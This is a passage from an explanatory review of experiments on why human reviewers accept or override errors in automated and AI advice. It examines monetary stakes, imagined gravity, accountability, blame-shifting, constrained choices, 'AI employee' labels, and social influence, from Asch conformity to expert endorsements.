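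Participants in the main comparison group received only a flat fee, and changed their prediction after seeing the program's in about 7.6% of cases. Another group also gained £0.20 for each correct prediction and lost £0.20 for each wrong one. Their rate differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Two further groups earned £0.10 each time they agreed with the program, whether or not it was right, and changed their predictions 6 and 8 percentage points more often than the comparison group.

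Each bonus group had only 20 people, while the comparison group had about 100, so the accuracy result is imprecise. Given the published margin of error, the bonus for accuracy could have lowered the rate of switching to about 4% or raised it to about 11%. Still, paying people this much to agree evidently changed what they did. Participants could earn that bonus just by agreeing, but to earn the one for accuracy they had to work out which of the program's predictions were wrong, and almost nobody could do that in this task.

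The bonus for accuracy gave participants a reason to follow the program more. If the program was right in 68% of cases, copying it every time would have earned £3.60 over the 50 cases. Participants in that group were right in 59.6% of cases, which would have earned them about £1.92. Higher stakes therefore gave people a reason to follow the machine in the crime predictions, but to ignore it in the film questions.

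Participants may not have worked through the payments at all. Under the milder of the two rules that rewarded agreement, they would earn more on average by contradicting the program if they were more than about 43% sure of being right, while under the stricter rule the threshold was about 86%. The effects of the two rules were statistically indistinguishable, but the groups were so small that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

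Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) also found no effect of payment in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. Their 493 online workers predicted whether defendants in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years, with advice from a model that was right about 66% of the time. In the last 15 cases, one group earned $0.27 for every correct prediction. A second group earned $0.36 for correctly predicting a rearrest and $0.18 for correctly predicting none, and a third had these two rewards reversed.

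These rewards gave the groups a strong reason to answer differently. Participants offered the larger reward for correctly predicting a re-arrest did best to predict one whenever they thought the chance was above one in three, while those offered the larger reward for the opposite answer did best to predict one only above two in three. Yet every group initially predicted a re-arrest in 57% to 59% of cases, and the groups relied on the model to a similar degree. At the end, 90% of participants still recalled the rewards correctly.

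This is weak evidence about higher stakes, because every participant could earn a bonus and only the way it was divided varied. But it raises doubt about the method. Fogliato and colleagues, who had found the same thing in a pilot study on loan repayments and increased the payments in response, suggest that small bonuses may be a poor substitute for the consequences that real decision makers face. In contrast, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants did respond to uneven penalties, predicting fewer new crimes when false accusations cost them more.

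### Imagining that the choice matters

Many researchers vary the stakes in the scenario they describe rather than the amount they pay participants. Saragih and Morrison gave 218 people hypothetical choices between an algorithm's advice and a human expert's, on matters ranging from films and restaurants to medical treatment and escape from a bush fire. Participants rated how significant each decision was and how likely they would be to take the algorithm's advice. They favoured the algorithm more when the decision was more significant, particularly if the algorithm had a far better record than the expert.

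In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues found the opposite. In November 2020, they asked 143 students in Germany to imagine running a business and choose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide its service. Each student considered one of six services. Mistakes could be disastrous in driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files, but would matter less in matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

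Students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the humans 60%. They received €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost them €0.40 on average in every scenario. In the three grave scenarios, 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% in the others. Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people rejected the better option more often when failure would do more damage.

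The percentages don't cleanly isolate the effect of gravity, because the services also differed in other ways. Weather forecasters have used computers for decades, while self-driving cars were much less established, and Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may have influenced the students. Only 22 to 25 students saw each service. The supposedly trivial services also scored 6.5 out of 10 for gravity on average, against 9.0 for the grave ones, and one of them, choosing recipes, scored 7.9. A better test would vary the gravity within one service, such as by comparing scans for a minor illness with scans for a deadly one.

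The two studies may be compatible. Perhaps people pay more attention to an algorithm's record when a decision is important, and want a large advantage before they hand it over. In Saragih and Morrison's scenarios the algorithm was sometimes far better than the expert, whereas the German students chose between 70% and 60%. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the scenarios differ in too many other ways to be sure of it.

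In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) studied how seeing an AI make a mistake affects people's trust in it. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. They watched an AI classify 14 images, and most of them saw it raise one false alarm. Afterwards, they rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

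Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came on the last image. Trust did not differ significantly overall between the military and social media settings, although late, severe mistakes lowered it noticeably among the military operators but not among the moderators. The severity of the mistake people had just seen therefore affected their trust more clearly than the general importance of the work.

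None of these studies shows whether people keep more or fewer wrong outputs when the stakes are higher. The students in Germany chose between two advisers before seeing any advice, and the participants in the image study only gave a rating. A patient might prefer a doctor to software for reading her scan, but that preference doesn't help her spot a mistake in the software's report. The people who judged X-rays for van Maanen and colleagues were also slightly warier of AI advice than of human advice, but they still accepted some of the AI's errors. One participant in the image study would trust the AI only "if a human has the final say", but we can't tell from this what that human would do.

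### Following a robot through a fire

Simulations can make danger feel closer than a written scenario can. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) say they study emergencies in virtual reality because staging real ones would be too difficult. Holbrook's university, UC Merced, describes simulations with heat, smoke and the smell of burning.

In a 2026 study from the university, a robot guided students through a virtual building, got lost and admitted its mistakes before an emergency began. Nearly three in five participants then followed the robot into mortal danger, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. A Russian news report, Подмосковье сегодня's *За роботом хоть в огонь* ("After the robot, even into the fire"), adds that 298 students took part, that the emergency was either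 a fire or a shooting, and that 59% of those given dangerous directions followed the robot.

Students followed a humanlike robot that gestured a lot in 69% of cases and less humanlike ones in 46% to 49%. Following was more closely related to liking the robot than to thinking it intelligent. When the researchers switched the robot off, participants looked for a way out by themselves, so they could act without it.

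Participants had good reason to doubt this robot because they had watched it get lost twice. It is less clear how easily they could see that a particular direction was wrong. In the group's simulations, robots have led people "past clearly marked exits", and in one study more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

Indifference doesn't explain well why people would walk towards a fire, even a virtual one. But the 59% doesn't show how danger affected the rate, because that would require a comparison with people who followed the same unreliable robot when nothing was wrong. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an older experiment that offers a rough comparison. During a mock fire in a real building, people followed a guide robot that had already proved unreliable, some of them after hearing that it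 had broken down. Most of the 42 volunteers were students, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016).

CBS News reported that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations that didn't involve an emergency. This is the opposite of what the indifference account predicts, since people followed the robot more when more seemed to be at stake. The researchers thought participants saw the robot as an authority figure in a stressful situation. But an emergency also brings confusion and time pressure, and either could make people follow a robot regardless of the stakes.

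Holbrook's group had earlier tested how people respond to a robot's advice about killing. Eurasia Review's *People Facing Life-Or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust In AI*, a reprint of the university's press release, describes two experiments in which participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They decided whether a target was an enemy to fire on, heard the robot's opinion, and could then change their minds. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it had limited abilities and might be wrong.

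Participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. (If the robot disagreed half the time, and people were as ready to give up right answers as wrong ones, final accuracy would have been about 57%, so the published figures are probably rough.) Participants never learned whether they had been right, and many must have been unsure of their first choices, since about 30% of those were wrong.

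To make the stakes feel real, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and urged them not to kill innocent people by mistake. In later interviews and surveys, participants indicated that they had taken the decisions seriously. If they had, people who care about a decision can still give up correct answers for worthless advice. As in the virtual fire experiment, there was no low-stakes version of the task for comparison, so participants might have given up even more correct answers if they had cared less.

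### Why the results point in different directions

The payments in these experiments were small. Participants who answered film questions with the AI's help were, on average, 73.5% sure of their answers. Under the checking rule, a reliable check at that confidence is worth the 26.5% chance of an error times the $0.20 difference between a right and a wrong answer, or 5.3 cents. At $12 an hour, that pays for about 16 seconds. Finding out what car a character drives in an Italian comedy would probably take longer, so a participant could care about the money, calculate correctly and still leave the answer unchecked.

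Larger payments might not help much if people are already trying. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that paying for accuracy barely changed people's predictions, even those made before seeing the program's, and concluded that participants wanted to be right anyway. Beck and colleagues also saw no noticeable improvement when they offered a bonus to people checking greenhouse gas figures. Participants may still care about accuracy without a bonus, since some enjoy getting answers right and others may worry that the researchers will reject careless work.

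Written scenarios can describe consequences larger than the small sums at stake in experiments, but participants know these consequences aren't real. Scenarios also tend to change several things at once. Reading an MRI scan is harder than choosing a recipe and involves a different technology, as well as a worse outcome if something goes wrong. If people prefer a human doctor for the scan, any of these differences may be the reason. Staged emergencies have the same problem, and they also make people afraid and rushed.

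Lack of skill limits all three methods. Offering a reviewer £0.20 or showing her a photograph of a bombed village won't teach her to tell a wrong output from a right one. She can only become more cautious in general or depend more on whatever seems most reliable, which may be the machine. This probably explains much of the difference between the film questions and the crime predictions. Some participants knew the film or could look it up, so money gave them a reason to use better information than the AI had offered. The people predicting crimes had no better information.

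A more informative experiment would keep the case and the wrong output the same and vary only the consequence of the error. For example, letting the error stand might cost a charity either five cents or fifty dollars of a real donation. Participants would be able to find the error by doing a check that takes a known amount of time, and the researchers would record who did it. That would show whether higher stakes lead people to check, and whether those who check then correct what they find. The experiment would still leave out some of what makes decisions serious at work, such as having to justify them to someone else.

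### How much indifference explains

The film experiments give the most direct evidence for the indifference account, but the effect was modest. Offering people ten cents a question removed between 9% and 14% of the wrong answers they gave with the AI's help, whereas the illustrative figures for the common-sense account assumed that higher stakes would cut the wrong-acceptance rate by more than half. Money also reduced wrong answers among people without the AI, so the part of the effect that reflects greater care with automated advice may be even smaller.

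Ten cents is a low stake, though, so the errors that remained don't prove that people would let errors stand if a job or a patient's health depended on the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues say that larger or reputational stakes might have had a larger effect. The drone and fire simulations suggest that strong motivation is not enough, but participants knew they were in a simulation.

The evidence is strongest where people have better information than the machine, or can easily get it. Raising the stakes then leads some of them to use that information. Low stakes have much less support as a general explanation of why people let errors stand, because many people in these experiments had something to lose and either believed the machine or could not show that it was wrong.

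## Feeling responsible and being held to account

Participants who had something real to lose in the experiments on stakes were risking their own money. At work, the person who stands to lose is usually someone other than the reviewer, so whether she bothers to check depends partly on whether she thinks of the decision as hers.

Felt responsibility and accountability both describe a person's position while she decides. *Blame* comes later, if other people judge that an error was her fault. Each can exist without the others. A conscientious teacher may feel fully responsible for a mark that nobody will ask about. Her colleague may have to justify to the head teacher a mark that he regards as the software's. A parent may blame either of them for an error they could not have seen.

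Accountability could make a reviewer more or less likely to override an automated decision. A teacher who expects questions from the head teacher may check the software's mark more carefully, counting the correct answers and finding the error. But she may also think that she could blame the software for a wrong 5, while a mistaken correction would be her fault alone. Keeping an automated decision so that some of the blame for an error falls on the system is called *blame-shifting*. If reviewers do this, they will override less when they are held to account.

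The effect of accountability may depend on what the reviewer knows about her audience. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite earlier research in which auditors who felt more accountable justified their conclusions more thoroughly when they didn't know their audience's views, and other research in which accountable people tailored their decisions to their audience's preferences. On that evidence, a teacher who knows that the head teacher is proud of the new grading software has less reason to look for its mistakes.

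### Telling people that they are responsible

The standard evidence that accountability helps is a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Before the task, the researchers made some participants answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), these participants checked the automated aid's recommendations more and made better decisions than participants who were not answerable in this way. If the instruments were as reliable as in Skitka's earlier flight task, participants could find the aid's errors just by looking at the instruments.

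Kupfer and colleagues expected the same thing in hiring. They asked 93 people in Austria, mostly psychology students, to imagine working in personnel selection. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles, and they had up to ten minutes for each job.

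One group read that they were responsible for the selection, that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they would be asked about their reasoning afterwards, although they never were. The control group read only how the dashboard worked. Software recorded how long participants spent on each screen, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened.

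The responsibility group did not check more than the control group. Checking would have been worthwhile, because participants who opened more profile pages tended to pick more of the suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.42 for the first job and 0.36 for the second.

The instruction seemed to make people feel more responsible. Participants were asked whether they had checked the dashboard's assessment *because* they felt responsible under the data protection law, and the responsibility group averaged 3.50 out of 5, against 2.64 in the control group. But the control group had not read about the law, so some of the gap may only show that people remembered their instructions. The responsibility group was also more inclined to say they had checked out of duty, although the software recorded no extra checking.

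With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small or moderate benefit. The accountability was also mild, since participants expected a few questions from researchers they would probably never meet again. But low motivation can't be the whole explanation, because another group in the same laboratory did check more. The instructions told both groups to verify the ratings, but only this group had also read that similar systems sometimes make errors.

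Participants in the flight simulation had to answer for how well they performed, while those in the hiring experiment had to answer for their reasons. The two studies also differ in task and technology. A participant in the hiring experiment who expected "The dashboard rated her highly" to pass as a reason had little need to open the profile, but it is unknown whether anyone thought this way.

### A number that somebody else will read

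In one experiment, Aghazadeh and colleagues found signs of both closer scrutiny and a search for cover. They asked people to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photographs, basic facts and the sale prices of similar properties. Participants then saw an estimate from either an algorithm called eValEstate or an estate agent called Val Jones, and gave a final figure. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, while others would report it to a lender on an application for a small business loan.

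When participants knew nothing about the adviser's record, those filling in the loan application relied more on the algorithm than those deciding whether to sell did. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who must report to others value an algorithm because it looks objective. In a supplementary experiment with the loan application, they told some participants to aim for objectivity and others for accuracy. Those aiming for objectivity preferred the algorithm to the agent more strongly.

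Other participants also learned the adviser's past accuracy rate, which was high but not perfect. This information made people deciding whether to sell rely more on both advisers. It also made people applying for a loan rely more on the agent, but had less effect on their reliance on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues think accountable people looked at the rate more critically and took it as a sign that the algorithm makes mistakes.

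An audience can therefore make an algorithm more attractive as a source and also make people less forgiving of its known flaws. The second effect resembles the careful checking that accountability is supposed to produce, but participants in this experiment had no errors to find. The experiment measured weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the estimate they are given, and moving towards a good estimate is sensible. The two versions of the task also differed in more than accountability. A loan applicant has a reason to want a high valuation, while an owner deciding whether to sell mainly needs a realistic one.

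### Cover for a judge

People worry most about blame-shifting when a decision may end in a death or a scandal. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, quote a scenario from the legal scholar Surden. A judge releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score, the defendant commits a crime, and critics discover that the judge ignored a precise-looking prediction in the file. Surden thinks adopting the recommendation is safer for the judge, who "can always point to the numerical risk score" afterwards.

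Albright looked for something similar in real bail decisions in Kentucky. According to Ozer and colleagues' summary of her study, a lenient recommendation from the algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. That is a relative increase, so if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 45 with the recommendation. The focus on marginal cases matters because an algorithm tends to recommend leniency for safer defendants, many of whom judges might have treated leniently anyway.

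Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for harm done by a released defendant if they followed a recommendation. Judges' greater leniency after a lenient recommendation fits this explanation, but it also fits less cynical ones. Judges may take the recommendation as evidence that the defendant is safe, use it to save time on a crowded court day, or think they are supposed to follow it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare judges who face different amounts of blame for the same mistake, such as those who are about to stand for re-election and those who aren't. The 50% figure also measures how much the recommendations influenced judges, not how often judges were wrong, since many of the lenient recommendations were presumably right.

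Ozer and colleagues tested whether following advice protects a decision-maker from blame. They gave 2,765 people in the United States a story about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

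Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Compared with a judge who had no advice, one who accepted the algorithm's recommendation of probation received about 9 points more blame on a scale converted to 0–100, and one who rejected its recommendation of prison received about 6 points more. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. The results were similar when the advice came from a probation officer.

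Both increases were small, and neither appeared in a second experiment with a new sample, so the algorithm probably made little difference to blame in either direction. This may be because participants who thought the judge had handed her judgment over to the algorithm blamed her more for agreeing with it, while those who generally trusted experts blamed her more for disagreeing.

This weakens the argument that an algorithm really shields judges from blame, but judges only have to *believe* that it does to try to shift blame onto it. They may also be thinking of newspaper editors, senior judges or political opponents, who can do more damage to a career than a member of the public who has read a paragraph about an invented case. Any of them might focus on the judge's decision to reject a risk score.

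In every version of the story, the judge released the driver, so the experiment did not test how people blame a judge for wrongly jailing someone. That error is usually invisible, because a person in jail can't show that he would have stayed sober. A judge who cared only about avoiding visible mistakes would jail more people whatever the algorithm recommended. This makes it hard to tell whether a judge who follows a recommendation to jail someone is afraid to override the algorithm or is just being cautious. Ozer and colleagues mention a similar case from *The New Yorker*, in which a school therapist said he would be unlikely to go against an AI evaluation that a pupil might be suicidal, because he could be liable. Decisions to follow lenient recommendations are more informative, because they expose the judge to visible mistakes.

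### Following a recommendation made at random

People sometimes follow recommendations that give them no information. Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald (2024), in *Beyond social influence*, ran two online experiments with 1,280 participants, who made a series of choices, some between two ways of dividing money between people and others between a safer and a riskier gamble. Depending on their group, participants saw no recommendation, one based on earlier participants' choices, or one that a computer had picked at random. They knew which kind they were getting.

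The random recommendations changed people's choices, and Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the overall effect of these recommendations and that of recommendations based on other people's behaviour. The change in choices did not come from a belief that the computer knew better.

One possible reason people follow recommendations is that they want to deflect responsibility. Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues give the example of a shopper who normally buys expensive, ethically produced coffee but picks the cheaper kind when the website recommends it. If people use recommendations as excuses, they should respond to a recommendation to be selfish but not to one to be fair, because nobody needs an excuse for being fair.

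When participants divided money between themselves and one other person, the pattern was reversed for recommendations based on earlier choices, and only those favouring the fair option made a difference. A follow-up study with 481 participants produced evidence that Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues call "partially consistent" with deflecting responsibility. It was equally consistent with undecided people using the recommendation as an anchor or tie-breaker, and with people feeling they ought to follow recommendations as such.

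None of these choices had a wrong answer, so participants who followed the computer weren't letting errors stand. But if a coin toss labelled as a recommendation can shift choices, another rival explanation for Kentucky is that some of the effect on judges may have come from simply having a recommendation, regardless of who would be blamed.

### When only one option is left

In the studies described so far, the reviewer could always choose otherwise. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible people feel when software removes some of their options. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject all those available. An AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending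 on the group.

In the first nine videos, the remaining actions always included the right one. In the tenth, every action ended in a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and the latter three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Those with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. They could still refuse to act, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, since doing nothing wouldn't save the drone.

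Their judgment seems fair. A person who can't affect the outcome lacks causal power, one of the conditions for moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues set out. It's less clear whether the overseers shifted some responsibility to the AI or felt that there was less responsibility overall. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change significantly. For the AI, the abstract reports no change, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

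Faas and colleagues point to a trade-off between performance and feeling responsible. Participants left with only one action made the best decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI had already made the choice for them. Leaving two or four actions brought no detectable improvement over leaving all six, so the only design that improved performance was also the one that made people feel least responsible. But the AI was simulated and perfectly accurate until the last video, where no correct action existed, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible also miss more errors. Participants also gave their ratings only after a crash, when it was comforting to believe they had had no choice.

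Many real reviewers have options that are hard to use in practice. A caseworker may be free to reject the system's decision, but if that means filling in a form, involving a supervisor and spending an afternoon on it, she may see herself much as the participants with one button did. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices", which make a person look responsible but give them little power to change anything.

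### An AI with a job title

Responsibility can also shift when the reviewer's powers stay the same. Some companies now give AI agents names, job descriptions and a place on the organisational chart. In a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examine whether this affects how carefully managers check the agents' work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts.

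The managers then reviewed and signed off five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, with planted errors that a careful reader could find. Everyone in the same field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers attributed them at random to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee.

The label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes across all the managers, but it did among those whose organisations already had AI agents on the organisation chart. The share of errors these managers caught was 7 percentage points lower when the documents supposedly came from an AI employee instead of an AI tool. This was a relative fall of 16%, which implies a drop from about 44% to 37%. With the employee label, they also assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

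The managers' requests for additional review rose by 22 percentage points from a base of about 50%, which simple indifference doesn't easily explain. They seem to have had doubts, or at least wanted somebody else to check the documents, while doing less checking themselves. They also treated documents attributed to human employees differently, so they weren't just trusting the AI as they would a junior colleague.

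The subgroup contains about 290 managers, fewer than a hundred for each label, which is small for findings this specific. If the result holds up, it is reasonable to attribute the difference within this group to the label, because labels were assigned at random. It is less clear why other managers didn't respond to the label, because companies with AI on their charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. The label changed both how many errors managers caught and how accountable they felt, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Managers may have caught fewer errors because they felt less accountable, or because "employee" suggested a more capable system.

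One manager told the researchers in an interview that if the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles and colleagues observe that a company can't discipline the technology, so the manager who signed the budget is still the one it can hold to account, whether or not the manager feels accountable.

### Responsibility in the checking rule

In the checking rule, p × L > c, L was the loss as the reviewer feels it. To show the part that responsibility plays, let L instead be the full loss, whoever suffers it, and let r be the share of it that she feels answerable for. She then checks only if

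r × p × L > c

In the earlier example, the reviewer spent $0.50 to check a case with a 10% chance of a $100 loss. That assumed she felt answerable for the whole loss (r = 1). If she feels answerable for only 4% of it (r = 0.04), she treats the $100 loss as a $4 one, and checking is worth 0.04 × 0.1 × $100 = $0.40 to her. That is less than the $0.50 it costs, so she doesn't check. The loss would have to exceed $125 before she did.

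A reviewer can therefore behave as if little were at stake when a great deal is. On the common-sense account, reviewers are indifferent when the stakes are low, but a low r would also lead them to leave the evidence unopened in a bail hearing or a cancer clinic. Someone who saw only the missed error would have trouble telling whether the reviewer thought the case was trivial or thought it was somebody else's job.

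None of these studies measured r. A rating of 3.5 out of 5 isn't a share of a loss, and the rule is only a way to organize the argument. The hiring experiment also doesn't fit the rule well. If the instruction about duty raised r, people should have checked more, but they didn't. The increase may have been too small to matter, or people may mostly have just said they felt more responsible. The warning about errors, which on this account raised p, did have the predicted effect.

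Blame-shifting requires two values of r, the share of the loss the reviewer expects to answer for, because she expects to answer for more if she wrongly overrides a decision than if she wrongly keeps it. Suppose her share is 0.6 for a mistaken override and 0.2 for a mistaken keep, and either mistake causes a $100 loss. If she is 70% sure that the automated decision is wrong, she expects to answer for 0.7 × 0.2 × $100 = $14 if she keeps it and 0.3 × 0.6 × $100 = $18 if she overrides it. She therefore keeps a decision that she believes is probably wrong. She would have to be more than 75% sure before overriding it, compared with more than 50% if the shares were equal.

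The size of the loss doesn't affect that threshold. If L rises from $100 to $10,000, both sides of the comparison grow a hundredfold and she still needs to be 75% sure. Higher stakes could persuade such a reviewer to open the file, or make an override seem worth the paperwork, but they wouldn't make her willing to override when she is less sure. The threshold changes only if the shares of blame change. They might well change if two colleagues had already approved the decision, since she could then expect to share the blame for keeping it with people as well as with a machine.

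## How other people's approval sways a reviewer

Sharing the blame is only one reason colleagues' approval might sway a reviewer. Psychologists studied how people respond to a group's wrong answer long before people reviewed AI output, and the best-known experiments used a task with an obvious right answer.

### A wrong answer from everyone else in the room

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Solomon Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which groups of students compared the lengths of lines. One card showed a single line and another showed three, and each student said aloud which of the three matched. Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others worked for the experimenter and all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the comparisons.

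The British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance* reports that people who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Among those who answered in a group, 76% gave the majority's wrong answer at least once, more than four in ten gave it at least four times, and almost 11% gave it ten times or more. Knowt's *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, a set of study notes on the fuller 1956 report, puts the overall rate of wrong answers at 36.8%, an average of about 4.4 out of 12, though nearly a quarter of participants never went along with the group.

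Embarrassment (normative influence) and self-doubt (informational influence) both contributed to these errors, and the headline figures don't separate them. Giving the right answer was embarrassing because participants had to contradict the group out loud. They also had good reason to doubt themselves. If a person misjudges such lines less than once in a hundred tries, a whole group would almost never make the same mistake by chance, so a participant might wonder whether he had misunderstood the task. Videos of the experiments show people squinting and looking at the lines from different angles.

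One dissenter greatly reduced conformity. In one variation, a member of the group chose a line that was even further from the right length than the majority's choice. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) reports that conformity then dropped to 9%. The dissenter gave no support for the right answer, so the break in unanimity must have caused most of the drop. In another variation, a partner answered correctly on the first six critical comparisons and then joined the majority. Participants resisted the group until he switched, then began giving wrong answers again.

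The people in these experiments could see the error, as the Greek teachers could. They were also a narrow group. Knowt's *Asch* lists the participants in the 1956 report as 123 white, male college students. The experiments involved no machine, and reviewers rarely have to announce their decisions in front of a group.

### Endorsement, norms and an audience

Research on AI often uses "social influence" for several situations that could affect a reviewer quite differently. In the grading example, they would look like this:

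- *Endorsement.* Two colleagues have approved the AI's 5 on this exercise.
- *A norm.* Most teachers at the school use the grading software, but nobody else has looked at this exercise.
- *An audience.* The head teacher can see how often the teacher changes the AI's marks.

Only endorsement can give the teacher evidence about this particular mark. The norm may suggest that the software is generally good, but that is weaker evidence and doesn't show whether the pupil got four answers right. The head teacher's attention is not evidence about the mark, so if it changes what the teacher does, it must be because of how she expects to be seen or treated.

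### Crowds, experts and algorithms

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) compares how much an algorithm and a crowd influence people's estimates. Across three online experiments, 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, saw advice, and could then change their estimate. The researchers told them that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. Only the stated source differed, and in the first two experiments the advice was always the true number.

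Participants generally moved further towards advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than towards advice labelled as coming from a crowd. In the first experiment, their weight of advice on easy photographs was about 0.11 higher for the algorithm, and this gap was another 0.04 wider on hard photographs. In the second experiment, there was no reliable gap on easy photographs, but the increase in the gap from easy to hard photographs was almost the same in all three experiments. That increase was small compared with the effect of difficulty itself, which raised the weight of advice from either source by about 0.15 in the first experiment.

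In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by just over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. They were somewhat less forgiving of the algorithm, but neither reduction looks large for advice that doubled the number of people they could see.

The crowd in these experiments was an alternative to the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer might lean towards the software if her colleagues disagreed with it on a hard case. The results don't show what happens when her colleagues endorse the software's mistake.

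In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked online workers in the United States to judge whether health headlines were true or false. Most were hard headlines, which people working alone judged correctly only 50% to 60% of the time. Each participant in the main phase saw verdicts from three, five or seven earlier participants, plus one that the researchers had made up and attributed to a health expert. Some participants also saw a verdict from an AI.

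The AI made mistakes only in the third experiment, which had 373 people in its main phase. One version of the AI judged about 80% of the headlines correctly and the other about 55%. Participants could only answer "true" or "false", so anyone who answered wrongly after seeing a wrong AI verdict had in effect kept it. The published regression implies that participants kept about 65% of the AI's wrong verdicts when the expert contradicted the AI, and about 72% when the expert agreed with it.

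That is an endorsement effect of about 7 percentage points. The wrong AI verdict had a much larger effect. In the same regression, the estimated share of wrong answers without the AI was about 40% when the expert was right and 48% when the expert was wrong, and seeing the AI's mistake added around 24 points in either case. These figures are approximate because the regression assumes the expert's influence was equally strong whatever the AI's verdict was. It therefore can't show whether an expert's approval makes a wrong AI verdict especially persuasive.

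The status of the person who approves probably matters too. In the first experiment, the experts only claimed to be qualified. In the second, participants read that the researchers had verified the experts' qualifications, and the expert's estimated influence was about twice as large. But the two experiments had different participants, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one within a single experiment.

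### Where using AI is normal

*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) examined whether people tolerate an algorithm's mistakes more when algorithms are the usual choice. About half of the 1,199 participants, all in the United States, read about a college where either human officers or algorithms conventionally screened applicants. They then learned that one of the two had failed a test by missing 16 of 30 students who would go on to drop out or fail.

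When human officers were the convention, 55.5% of participants who had read about the officer's mistakes still recommended humans for the future, but only 10.8% of those who had read about the algorithm's mistakes recommended algorithms. When algorithms were the convention, the figures were almost equal, at 18.0% for humans and 19.3% for algorithms. The other participants read about factory tests of loudspeakers. Among them, the share who would stay with an algorithm after its mistakes rose from 6.0% to 30.7% when algorithms were the convention.

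Opinions of the mistakes themselves changed much less. On a scale from 1 to 6 for seriousness and concern, participants rated the admissions algorithm's mistakes 5.01 when humans were the convention and 4.91 when algorithms were. The gap between humans and algorithms narrowed mostly because participants judged the human officer more harshly, at 4.60 instead of 4.23. Participants seem to have been more reluctant to abandon an algorithm when it was established, even though they didn't think much better of its mistakes.

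It is hard to isolate the effect of other people's behaviour here, because Tariq and colleagues described the conventional method as ten years old, used by 85% of the industry, and essential to the system it belonged to. Only the 85% figure concerns what others do, and participants might have wanted to keep any method that a college had come to depend on. They also knew about the mistakes and were choosing a method for the future rather than reviewing a single output. A manager could sensibly keep a grading system that most schools use and still correct a wrong grade.

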